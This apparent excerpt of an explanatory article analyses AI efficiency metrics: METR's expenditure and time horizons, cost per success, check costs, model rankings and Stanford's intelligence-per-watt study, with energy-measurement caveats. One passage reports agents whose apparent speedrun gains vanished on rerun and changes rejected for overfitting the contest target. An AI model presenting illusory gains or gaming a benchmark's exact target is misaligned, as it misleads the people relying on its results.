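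The marginal return, here the points gained from a tenfold increase in spending, shows whether a larger budget is worth trying. It is the same at every budget only if the score forms a straight line when plotted against spending on a logarithmic axis. The marginal return also leaves out the starting score, so a model that scores near zero can have a higher one than a model that is nearly perfect.

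Calculating score net of cost requires knowing what a point is worth to the buyer. METR then finds the spending level that maximizes the value of the score minus the cost, and converts the result into the score that would be equally attractive at no cost. In the example, a buyer who values a point at $1 should spend about $4 on model A, while one who values it at $100 should spend about $870 on model B. The preferred model changes from A to B at about $16 a point. This measure identifies the right choice for a particular buyer, but it doesn't give a general ranking because buyers value points differently.

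The same problem arises with real models. When ARC Prize compared reasoning systems from every major laboratory in June 2025, it found no overall winner on ARC-AGI-1. It recommended OpenAI's o3 to people who wanted the highest accuracy regardless of cost, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to those who wanted a balance between accuracy and cost.

### The expenditure horizon

Another way to reduce the curve to one number is to compare it with what people achieve for the same money. Agents often do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The number, called the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people start to do better than the agent.

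METR (2026) estimated the human labor behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%. It combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind each record and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

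METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, with 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their programs, so their horizons are zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while people would be expected to gain 4% for $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others because they fit the contest's exact target too closely.

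METR explains the shape of the agents' curves by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples on the low branches, but sending it out again doesn't double the harvest because it can't reach the rest. For the same reason, retrying a question helps little when the model failed because the question was too hard.

The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

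| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the estimated human cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR's estimate of the human cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since it leaves out most of the research that inspired the contributors. Its estimates of the agents' costs are also probably too high. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of those costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted chip time, though it doubts that a better setup would change the horizons much.

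The measure will stop working if agents become cheaper than people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. METR's review suggests comparing costs at a fixed score in that case. Another option is to calculate the most money an agent can save. If a 1% improvement costs $500 with an agent and $2,500 with human labour, the agent saves $2,000, and the developer can then switch to people for the harder improvements. These results also predate the strongest current models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

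### New tasks or cheaper tasks

If newer models simply did the same work with less compute, their curves would shift to the left and one efficiency ratio would describe the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of tokens it needs to solve them.

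Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, the original five and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, because the harder tasks that only they can solve need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated it on tasks that every model could solve and got much the same result.

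A ratio based on spending at a fixed score misses most of this progress. If the old model can't do a task at any price, the ratio has no finite value. AISI found a similar change in cybersecurity, where models released since November 2025 can benefit from 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators normally allow. Older models mostly stopped improving before reaching budgets that large.

The cost of a task can fall much more than the number of tokens used. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released in November 2026, matches the overall score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for Sol as for Astra. If that ratio applied to all the tokens, Sol would have used about three-quarters as many, and most of the saving would have come from the lower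 price. This is compatible with the AISI result, because developers can make each token much cheaper to produce while the number of tokens in a solution changes little.

Even so, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. When they held the cost per benchmark run constant, scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The slowdown was much smaller on a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark.

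Higher spending per task can reflect larger tasks rather than worse returns. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* separates this from using more compute on the same task. For example, a model that does a $50 job for $5 might be followed by one that does a $5,000 job for $500. Spending per task has risen 100-fold, but both models cost a tenth of what a person would. If the newer model instead spent $25 on the original $50 job, it would be using more compute for the same work. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in line with human working time, which suggests that much of the growth in agents' bills comes from larger tasks. GPQA's questions have stayed the same, however, so the extra spending there went on answering them better.

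## Long tasks and the cost of a finished job

A long job is often worth nothing until it is complete, so a model that makes slightly too many mistakes can be useless for it at any budget. Researchers first debated such thresholds when comparing the test scores of small and large language models.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Typically, models below some size do no better than random guessing, and above that size scores rise well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a developer could spend money on scale for a long time without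 seeing progress, and could give up just short of the threshold without knowing it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring, because the tests often gave credit only for a completely correct answer. As with a hundred-step question, this scoring hides steady gains on each part until the model starts getting whole answers right. If the answer is a 20-digit number, a model that gets 70% of digits right and one that gets 80% right both score close to zero, although the second makes a third fewer mistakes. When Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous measures instead, such as prediction loss, most of the curves became smooth.

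They acknowledged that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models for them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed this suggestion and reported discontinuous behaviour even with continuous measures. This is evidence that a jump can remain when the metric changes, but it is weak evidence about the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed, which appeared in much larger models.

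Both positions are partly right. If an evaluator records only passes and failures, small models all score zero, and those scores can't be used to predict when larger models will succeed, as Wei and colleagues warned. An evaluator who records the error rate per token can often predict the improvement, as Schaeffer argued. But however the results are recorded, there is still a threshold for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct. For example, a payroll program that applies 99 of 100 rules correctly still pays people the wrong amount.

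### Step errors and task length

The same arithmetic gives a rule for how long a task a model can finish. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, any wrong step ruins it, and the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. It finishes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(*q*) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(*q*) / ε

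The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Under this approximation, halving the step error doubles the task length. Fogelson and colleagues, who credit the derivation to a 2026 paper by Sinha and colleagues, use the approximation to explain why a small change in a bounded error rate can produce a large change in an unbounded task length.

| Success per step | Steps finished 50% of the time | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
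|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it do jobs twice as long with the same chance of success. Job length also depends on the success rate required. A buyer who needs 99% of jobs to succeed must keep them 69 times shorter than one who accepts 50%.

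Only errors that the agent fails to repair count towards ε. An agent that runs its program, sees it crash and corrects the fault has still completed the step. An agent that gets better at checking its work can therefore finish longer tasks, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

### METR's time horizon

Real projects don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the time horizon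 is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem, so the chain of steps is a reasonable first model of what METR measures.

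The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas METR's previous set was unreliable above 16 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) more loosely describes the newest models as able to finish tasks that would take a person about a work week.

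Task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, so in the chain model the rate of unrepaired errors per step must be falling about tenfold a year. Pretraining alone would explain a much slower fall. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the 11-fold annual growth in effective compute that Fogelson and colleagues assume would lengthen tasks by only about 45% a year. Matching METR's trend would require step errors to fall almost in proportion to effective compute. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the most likely reason for the faster fall, because it rewards an agent for finishing and so for catching its own mistakes.

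A buyer who needs more reliability would get a much shorter horizon. Under the chain model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% one. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore mean about 9 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%, and one of 40 hours would mean about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

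Human time has a true zero, so hours of horizon per dollar is a more defensible ratio than index points per dollar. But each extra hour does not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis showed that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

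The level of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate, but it does matter to a buyer comparing a model's horizon with the length of her jobs.

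### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with precise instructions and an automatic test of success, which much real work lacks. Faisal describes a new task in which METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. Staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model's work had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them.

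Companies that record how their own staff use AI find much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

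If the chain model held in both settings, a 33-fold shorter horizon would mean 33 times as many unrepaired errors per step. More likely, some everyday tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context or a vague request. Naam's critics also object that the index may be a poor basis for the extrapolation and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Accounting for these problems could shrink the gap, but their effects would have to be very large to close it. A buyer who estimates costs from a horizon measured on clean tasks will probably underestimate the cost of messy ones.

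### Cost per success

When a model can fail, a success costs more on average than a single attempt. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their cost per success, *C*/*R*, where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/*R* of them on average, so *C*/*R* is the expected cost of one correct answer. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success.

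Suppose model A costs $1 an attempt and gets 95% of steps right, while model B costs $10 an attempt and gets 99.5% right. A job succeeds only if every step is right.

| Steps in the job | A finishes | A's cost per success | B finishes | B's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | $1.29 | 98% | $10.25 |
| 20 | 36% | $2.79 | 90% | $11.05 |
| 50 | 7.7% | $13.00 | 78% | $12.85 |
| 100 | 0.6% | $169 | 61% | $16.51 |
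| 200 | 0.004% | $28,500 | 37% | $27.25 |

A produces almost eight times as many successes per dollar as B on five-step jobs, but B produces ten times as many as A on hundred-step jobs. The two models are equally good value at about 50 steps. Only the job length differs between the rows. Every additional 20 steps multiplies A's cost per success by 2.8 and B's by only 1.1. A benchmark of short questions will therefore favour the cheap model, and the size of its lead doesn't predict how the two compare on long jobs.

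The example unrealistically assumes that an attempt costs the same however long the job is. If A instead costs one cent a step and B ten cents, the dollar figures change, but the models still break even at about 50 steps, because that point depends only on the tenfold price difference and the two error rates.

The assumption that attempts are independent is more serious. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A buyer who saw a success rate near 50% might budget for two attempts per task, but one attempt would be enough for about a third of her tasks, and no number of attempts would finish another third. The more a model's failures come from tasks it cannot do at all, the more a cost per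 success calculated from its average score understates the cost of getting everything done.

Erol and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question and allowing a human expert to answer. They assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, and count the cheaper of the model and the expert on each question. The result is always finite. This table gives some of their averages, in dollars per correct answer, for models released between mid-2024 and early 2025:

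| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (small) | 0.000048 | 18.58 | 15.33 |
| GPT-4o (large) | 0.0023 | 14.07 | 14.01 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.019 | 8.07 | 2.85 |
| o3-mini (small reasoning) | 0.0011 | 8.18 | 2.03 |

For addition, o1 costs about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama. On AIME problems it costs less than a fifth as much, because Llama often needs the expert to step in. Erol and colleagues also tested ways of getting more accuracy from a given model, such as majority voting and asking it to revise its answer, but the small gains rarely justified the extra cost.

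### Paying to notice failures

The example's most optimistic assumption is that someone notices every failure for free. If checking an attempt costs *V*, the cost per success becomes (*C* + *V*) / *R*, because the buyer pays to check every attempt. With a $5 check, A and B break even at 20 steps instead of 50. With a $50 check, which is 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, B is cheaper for any job of four steps or more. As the cost of checking rises, a model's reliability matters more and its price matters less.

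Inexpensive checks during a long job can greatly reduce the cost of finishing it with an error-prone model. Suppose model A costs one cent a step and model B ten cents, and a free automatic test checks the work after every five steps. If a test fails, the model repeats only those five steps. A then finishes a hundred-step job for $1.29 on average, and B for $10.25. Without the tests, A's average cost was $169. Its cost per step is now close to that of a short job, although its error rate is the same.

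The number of steps between reliable checks therefore matters more than the total number of steps in a job. This is one reason to be careful about using METR's horizons to estimate cost. METR chooses tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, but the more easily a company can split and test its own work, the longer the jobs it can give to a cheap model.

### Rankings by testers and sellers

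Public comparisons of models seldom include these costs. Artificial Analysis runs each model on a set of benchmarks, combines the scores into an Intelligence Index, and compares the index with what the tests cost to run. This is much better than comparing list prices, because it accounts for how many tokens each model uses. When two models have the same score, as GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do, their costs can be compared directly.

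The comparison is harder to interpret when the scores differ. An average over several benchmarks is not the probability of finishing any particular job, so dividing cost by the index does not give a cost per success. The total cost also depends on the mix of tests. If an index has 1,000 short questions and 100 long jobs, a model that costs one cent per question and $2 per job costs $210 to test, and a model that costs three cents per question and $1 per job costs $130. The second model is 38% cheaper on this index, but a buyer who only wants short answers would pay three times as much for it.

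A high index score doesn't guarantee usable work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. If people have to redo the work, the cost per success is close to what those people charge, however cheap the model is.

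Sarah Friar's *A scorecard for the AI age* (OpenAI, July 2026) introduces a more complete measure called "useful intelligence per dollar". A company decides what counts as a finished task, such as a resolved customer complaint or a code change that passes its tests. It then calculates its cost per success by dividing the full cost of the work, including employees' time, human review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that met the standard. Friar also recommends tracking how much work is ready to use, how much needs correction, and how much a person has to take over.

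The product comparisons in the same article use a narrower measure. On a test of long engineering tasks called DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 69.9%, and Sol's estimated cost was 36.2% lower. Dividing cost by success rate makes Sol's cost per success 39% lower. If one attempt by Fable costs $1 and human review costs $10 per attempt for either model, Sol's total cost per success is $14.63, 7% less than Fable's $15.74. Most of Sol's advantage disappears in this example because the calculation includes review, a cost that Friar herself tells companies to count.

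### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download, in December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

If one attempt by Opus costs one unit, a success costs 0.1 / 0.65 = 0.15 units with Ergo and 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 units with Opus, or 7.6 times as much. This is the right comparison for a buyer who has an automatic test for every task, provided a model that fails has a fair chance of passing on another try.

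Many buyers will instead use whatever the model produces first and pay for the consequences if it is wrong. Let a failure cost *F* times as much as one Opus attempt, whether in an engineer's time or in damage from faulty code. A task then costs 0.1 + 0.35*F* on average with Ergo and 1 + 0.15*F* with Opus, so Ergo costs more when *F* is above 4.5. If an Opus attempt costs $2, that threshold is $9, or less than four minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

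| How the buyer uses the model | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retries until a free test passes | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| One attempt, a failure costs 1 unit | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| One attempt, a failure costs 4.5 units | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| One attempt, a failure costs 20 units | 7.10 | 4.00 |
| Ten tasks that must all pass, tested only at the end | 74 | 51 |

In the bottom row, each coding task is one step in a ten-task project. Ergo gets all ten tasks right 1.3% of the time and Opus 20%, so Opus is cheaper per finished project even when failures do no damage. Opus becomes cheaper once a project reaches nine tasks in a row.

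A buyer with a free and reliable test can use both models, giving every task to Ergo first and passing only the failures to Opus. Each task then costs 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45 units on average, less than half the price of using Opus for everything. At least 85% of tasks pass, because Opus still attempts every task that Ergo fails. The bill will be somewhat higher if the tasks that defeat Ergo also take Opus longer than usual. She would not have found this arrangement from either model's success rate per dollar alone.

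## Stanford's "intelligence per watt"

Giving easy work to a cheap model and only hard work to an expensive one can save electricity as well as money. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI wanted to know how much of the work people now send to data centres could be done by small models on their own computers. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single measure, a model's average accuracy divided by the average power, in watts, that the chip draws while the model answers.

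Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite the personal computer as a precedent. PCs took over many jobs from mainframes without ever matching their speed, because they became efficient enough to do what users needed on the power available in a home or office. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they note that 77% of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or writing, which they think small models can handle.

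### The study and its main result

The study used just over a million queries. About half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions. It also included 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Replies to questions with known answers were marked right or wrong. For the ChatGPT prompts, another model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and counted it as correct if it was at least as good.

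The researchers ran more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, from workstation cards to data-centre hardware. Each chip handled one query at a time while software measured its power draw every 50 milliseconds. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token. Some much larger models qualify because their mixture-of-experts design activates only part of the network at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 120 billion parameters but uses fewer than 20 billion per token.

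For each year, the study paired the best local model with the best local machine. The last column shows power, which is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and machine | Accuracy | Points per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 | 171 W |

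Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware.

The factor of 3.1 is 71.3 divided by 23.2. No model can answer more than 100% of the queries correctly, so better accuracy can multiply the ratio by at most another 1.4 on this set. After that, the ratio can rise only if power falls. The size of the gain also depends on the scale used, since the odds of a right answer improved 8.2-fold over the same two years.

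The hardware factor of 1.7 is the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts, but the model probably accounts for some of that fall. The study's results for four Qwen3 models on the same Apple machine imply that the machine drew about 352 watts when running each of them, twice as much as with GPT-OSS-120B. If the 2025 entry had been Qwen3-14B, which got 59.5% right, accuracy per watt would have risen only 2.1-fold since 2023. The hardware factor would have been below one, because the Apple machine would have drawn more power than the 2023 card.

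The paper also measures accuracy per joule, which is accuracy divided by the energy used per query. This rose 18-fold in 16 months, with models contributing about a factor of three and hardware a factor of 5.9. Newer chips draw less power and finish sooner, but only the per-joule measure includes the time saved. Hardware contributed more than models to the gain per joule, although models contributed more to the gain per watt.

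### Rankings per watt and per joule

The two ratios can also rank the same models differently. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, the larger of these two Qwen3 models wins per watt and loses per joule:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 69.5% |
| Power | 253 W | 253 W |
| Energy per query | 6,600 J | 11,800 J |
| Points per watt | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| Points per kilojoule | 8.7 | 5.9 |

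The chip draws the same power with either model, so dividing by watts ranks them by accuracy alone. But Qwen3-32B takes about 46 seconds per query and Qwen3-8B about 26. Each additional right answer from the larger model takes about 43,000 joules, almost four times the smaller model's average of 11,500 joules per right answer.

Accuracy per joule usually favours weaker systems. Storing a model's numbers with fewer digits saves energy and makes the model slightly less accurate. In Stanford's tests, cutting Qwen3-14B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0% and its energy use 3.2-fold. Accuracy per joule therefore rose 2.9-fold, although the model made 12% more mistakes.

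Phones do very well per watt because they draw so little power. This table compares Qwen3-4B with 4-bit numbers on a phone and on two workstations:

| | iPhone 16 Pro | Apple M4 Max | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.0% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Power | 9.5 W | 240 W | 220 W |
| Time per query | 36.8 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Energy per query | 350 J | 840 J | 550 J |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the phone achieves about seven times the workstations' accuracy per watt. The accuracy and power figures in the table give about 20 times, so the published ratio is probably a mistake. The phone's lead is smaller per joule, at 2.1 times the Apple machine's accuracy and 1.3 times the Nvidia card's, because it takes 10 to 15 times as long to answer.

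A device with no ability could have a higher intelligence per watt than every system in the study. A chip that draws one milliwatt and guesses at random among the ten options on each MMLU Pro question would score about 10%. That is about 10,000 percentage points per watt, 24,000 times the best figure for 2025.

Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule can also rank hardware differently. In a small test of 80 command-line tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 39.7% on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and 37.5% on the Apple machine. The Apple machine had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt because it drew 295 watts to the server's 1,151, but the server had three times the accuracy per joule because it finished 11 times faster.

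### The case for the metric

Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that watts are the right unit for devices that can easily overheat, and joules for anyone with limited energy. They concede that accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability, but want a standard number that reflects progress in both models and chips. They found that switching the software that runs the models changed accuracy per watt by only 3 to 12% and mostly preserved the rankings.

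A limit on power is a good reason to measure a model's power draw, but not to divide accuracy by it. If a laptop can supply 50 watts, its owner should want the most accurate model that runs within 50 watts, even if a much weaker 5-watt model has more accuracy per watt.

The ratio works well when the accuracies are equal or nearly equal. The B200 has 1.4 times the Apple machine's accuracy per watt on the Qwen3 models and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule across several models. Each comparison uses the same model on both machines, so it is in effect a comparison of power or energy. The ratio can also compare different models with similar accuracy. On the B200, GPT-OSS-120B gets 71.3% right with about 10,500 joules per query, and Qwen3-32B gets 69.5% right with 11,800. GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate and uses less energy, so choosing between them doesn't require a ratio.

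### How much work small models can take over

The study's best-known figure is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries, meaning that at least one of the 20 or more models got each of those queries right. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 71.4%, so reaching 88.7% would require knowing in advance which model to ask. Counting a query as answered when any model gets it right also makes a group look strong. On MMLU Pro, at least one of 20 programs guessing independently at random would be right on 88% of the questions. The local models together beat the best of three leading data-centre models on three of the four sets of queries, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to this selection effect.

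They also simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. A router, a program that picks a model for each query, chose between four small models on Apple machines and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router used 80.4% less energy than sending everything to the large model, and one that chose correctly 80% of the time used 64.3% less. According to the paper, most of the saving came from using smaller models, not from the local hardware. The same small models would probably save more energy in a data centre, where one chip can serve many users at once.

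Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning questions. The researchers sorted questions into five levels by the size of the smallest model that could solve them in August 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the success rate rose by 54 percentage points on the third level and by 24 on the fourth, to 32%. On the fifth level, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. That level consists of questions the 2025 models failed, so a low score in 2025 was nearly guaranteed. The useful finding is that it held 16.5% of the reasoning questions.

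The overall average depends on the mix of queries. A larger share of hard reasoning questions would lower accuracy and leave models more room to improve. The study mostly covers single questions and answers. According to the blog post, local models trail the best models by up to 45 points on tasks such as using software tools and reading long documents. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also warn that the model that judged the chat replies may be biased, and that their power readings may be off by 10 to 15%.

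### Koomey's series

The historical trend that inspired the metric comes from Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*. They divided the number of calculations each machine could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour, relying mainly on Nordhaus's performance data. From 1946 to 2009, calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, an increase of about a trillion-fold. Efficiency was already improving this quickly before microchips existed, doubling every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, from 1946 to 1958.

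Unlike accuracy, the number of calculations has no maximum. The trend also means that the energy needed for a fixed amount of computation halved about every year and a half. That made laptops and mobile phones possible, since batteries improved much more slowly.

Progress has slowed since then. Koomey reanalysed the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, when shrinking transistors stopped reducing their power use as much as before. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar found 2.29 years for supercomputers in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (2024). Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the leading AI chips, but a broader Epoch AI analysis of graphics chips used for machine learning found three years.

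| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 56% |
| All computers | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 31% |
| Supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 35% |
| Leading AI chips | to 2024 | 2 years | 40% |
| Graphics chips for machine learning | varies | 3 years | 26% |

All these figures describe machines at full load, but most computers are idle much of the time. Typical business servers approached full load only 5 to 15% of the time, according to Koomey and colleagues. Koomey argues that efficiency in typical use matters more for such machines, and reports that it improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016.

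### Why energy figures for AI are hard to compare

An AI chip draws a lot of power even when it is lightly loaded, so energy per query depends heavily on batch size, the number of queries it handles at once. With Qwen3-8B, the B200 drew 255 watts for a single query and 883 watts for a batch of 64, but the energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested three models this way:

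| Model | Points per kilojoule, one query | Points per kilojoule, 64 queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9 | 105 | 11.8-fold |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.2 | 81 | 11.2-fold |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 132 | 19.7-fold |

The Stanford paper concludes that rankings stay stable as batch size changes, but GPT-OSS-120B moves from last place to first. Accuracy per watt is even more misleading. If accuracy stays the same, Qwen3-8B's accuracy divided by the chip's total power falls 3.5-fold with the larger batch, although each answer takes a twelfth of the energy.

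Batching also widens the gap between laptops and data centres, because someone using a model on their own computer normally asks one question at a time. Running GPT-OSS-120B, the B200 gets 1.6 times the Apple machine's accuracy per joule with single queries and 31 times with batches of 64. The study's main comparison uses single queries, so it leaves out most of the data centre's advantage. The paper partly acknowledges this by calling single queries conservative for data-centre chips.

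Studies also differ in what they measure. The Stanford figures count only the energy used by the AI chip, leaving out the rest of the computer and the building. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) also measures only the chip, but once the batch is full. It estimates that chips use 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, while Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts their share at less than half. Converting a chip's energy into the building's total would mean multiplying by 1.4 to 2 on the first estimate and by more than 2 on the second.

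These differences add up when someone combines several studies. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gives about 3 to 4 joules per token for models with around 65 billion parameters, but warns that its sources differ in software, workload, batching and measurement boundaries. Common rules help, and *MLPerf Power* (2024) sets out a standard way to measure the energy use of machine-learning systems and reports 1,841 measurements on 60 systems.

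Even standard efficiency figures may measure different things. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives 73 billion operations per second per watt for the most energy-efficient supercomputer in June 2026, and Epoch AI gives up to 1,400 billion for Nvidia's H100. The supercomputer was solving a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while the H100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. TOP500 also notes that larger machines of the same design tend to be slightly less efficient.

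### Energy per query and per task in 2026

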